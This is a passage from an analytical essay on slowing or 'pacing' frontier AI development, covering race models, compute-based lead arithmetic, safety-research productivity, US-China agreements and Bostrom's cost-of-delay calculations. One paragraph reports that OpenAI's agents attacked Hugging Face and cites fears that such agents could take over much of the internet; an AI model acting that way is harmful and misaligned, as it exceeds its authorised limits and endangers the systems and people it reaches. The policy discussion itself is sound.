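Information about rivals can also either encourage or discourage restraint. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead with internal models before its rival notices. The second result fits today's industry better, since companies can change course within weeks. It supports Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees so they can check whether companies keep their promises.

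Spending more on safety lowers the risk only modestly if the race continues. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models a race in which companies must give 25% of their compute to safety research. They put the other 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, it falls to 4%. In September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for audits but has no penalties and no rule about speed. Gan's calculations suggest the accord will not slow the race.

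### Spending a lead

A leading developer can slow down on its own until its rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads its closest rival by four to eight months, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. It points out that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal.

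The growth of computing power makes a lead more valuable. If a company's compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year. A company that normally gives half of its compute to capability research can start a year late and use the same number of chips at each stage, with a share of only

50% × 2^(−12/6) = 12.5%

It follows the same research path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, always exactly a year behind the original schedule.

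Gan builds a policy from this. For a year, the company stops improving its models and gives all its compute to safety. It then spends 18 months repeating the original development path with an eighth of its compute, and uses the rest for safety research. The policy aims to keep the hazard below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and to reach every milestone no more than a year late.

The company can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. At Gan's central estimate of 2.9 months per halving, this would take 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57% as productive as that estimate (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises. Gan's policy keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. It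 leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at that level and a 2% risk at the central estimate.

But customers get no service for two and a half years, and a company like Anthropic couldn't meet its existing purchase commitments without revenue from them. Gan assumes that compute grows whatever the company does, so only a government could realistically fund this version.

If the central estimate is right, the company could choose a cheaper version in which it stops for seven and a half months, then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The risk is again 8%. Customers lose 4% of the value of their service over five years, though about half of it in the first two. The company would still need outside money or patient investors. It would also have to know in advance how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

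### Can the United States afford it?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is computing power. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American company's research 1.9 times as fast as its rival's at equal capability. The American company could match its rival's pace with about 29% of the compute it uses for research, and use the rest for safety and security.

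Pacing might also add less delay than it seems to. Parrack notes that OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to pauses and a cancelled release after safety failures. Time spent on security could protect the lead as well, because a lead of several months disappears if China steals the latest model.

The comparison between companies ignores that China might pool its chips, an objection Parrack also considers. Suppose five American companies shared nine units of compute equally while China put its one unit into a single project. Each American company would have only 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project and, by the square-root rule, would do research about a third faster. The United States could still delay somewhat without falling behind, but it would probably have to pool its own chips to delay much longer.

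An international agreement could make a longer delay possible, but it would become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between the United States and China. If both countries stop at the same capability while their compute keeps growing, each could secretly pass the agreed limit faster every year, leaving inspectors less time to notice. This problem grows faster the more alike the two countries are, so a pause between close rivals is more fragile.

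### A year or many years?

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, asked for American support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Its 1,386 signatories include Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, two of OpenAI's founders. The signatories want governments to have the option of slowing AI development, but the letter doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. Another signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

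Amodei went further in September, arguing that companies should slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed outside evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

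In November Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

Lifland replied that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

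Lifland is right that Amodei's two positions are hard to combine. A lead of a year doesn't leave time for many years of research, so Amodei needs safety research to succeed quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI can go well. But the AI Futures Project has no measurement showing that safety research takes many years either. Its plan also depends on an agreement that may never be reached. The United States would give up little by pausing early to find out whether China is willing to negotiate, provided it could resume before losing its lead.

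Others doubt that an agreement is possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. President Trump downplayed calls for a slowdown in September 2026, according to an NPR report cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Some people see the danger of losing control as a reason to race, since a careful developer might build AGI before a careless one does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that this reasoning underestimates the risks, overestimates what the winner gains and ignores the alternatives.

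Even supporters of pacing disagree about what it means. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that pacing, unlike a pause, adjusts the speed of development, but that nobody has agreed on how to do this. He expects policymakers to adopt a flawed method unless supporters develop a workable one soon.

### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and that many of these people would therefore live if it came sooner. Amodei accepts that some people would die because of a delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

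In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If they gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. It also compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that launching today is better than launching in five years.

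In Bostrom's later calculations, which do compare dates, the best delay is usually zero when the starting risk is low, and less than ten years in most other cases. It is longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress, because a short wait is enough if research is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause can go wrong. For example, it could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, move research into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some apply less to pacing. Companies could keep offering today's models to doctors and scientists while developing stronger ones more slowly, so some of the medical benefits would still arrive on time.

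### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement about delay is about facts, even among people who share Bostrom's concern for everyone alive today. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If a year's pause cut the risk of a fatal catastrophe from 75% to 15%, as in Gan's most favourable case, it would clearly be worth it.

Now suppose the risk is 5% and each year of safety research removes a fifth of it. The first year raises the chance of survival from 95% to 96%, a relative gain of about 1%. That is more than the current annual death rate of 0.75%, so waiting is worthwhile, but only for the first two years. Bostrom's basic calculations would favour launching at once, because they assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This rate fits an average remaining life of 40 years, but it is more than three times the current rate and therefore overstates how many people would die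 during a short delay.

Experiments could reduce some of these factual disagreements. Researchers could develop a safety method on one model and measure how well it works on the next, which would help show whether early safety knowledge still applies to later models. Governments could test whether inspectors can find hidden chips. The chance of a catastrophe that has never happened is harder to measure.

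Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist, though in the forum discussion of the paper he says he wouldn't endorse that view all things considered. Someone who also cares about all future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce a small risk of extinction. People alive today also have different interests. An 80-year-old with cancer has more to gain from speed than a healthy 20-year-old, and a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier launch.

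Who should decide is also partly a question of values. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the head of the leading company set the industry's speed, even if his concern is sincere. Anthropic would benefit from rules that kept its rivals behind. But a company can have a commercial interest in a slowdown and still be right about the danger, so the objection supports public control more than it supports going faster.

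The fear of authoritarian rule involves both kinds of disagreement. Whether China would win a race is a factual question, but how bad that would be compared with a catastrophe is a value judgment. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's game, this judgment is part of the enmity *e*. It also affects the danger, because the more each side dreads the other's victory, the less care the leader takes.
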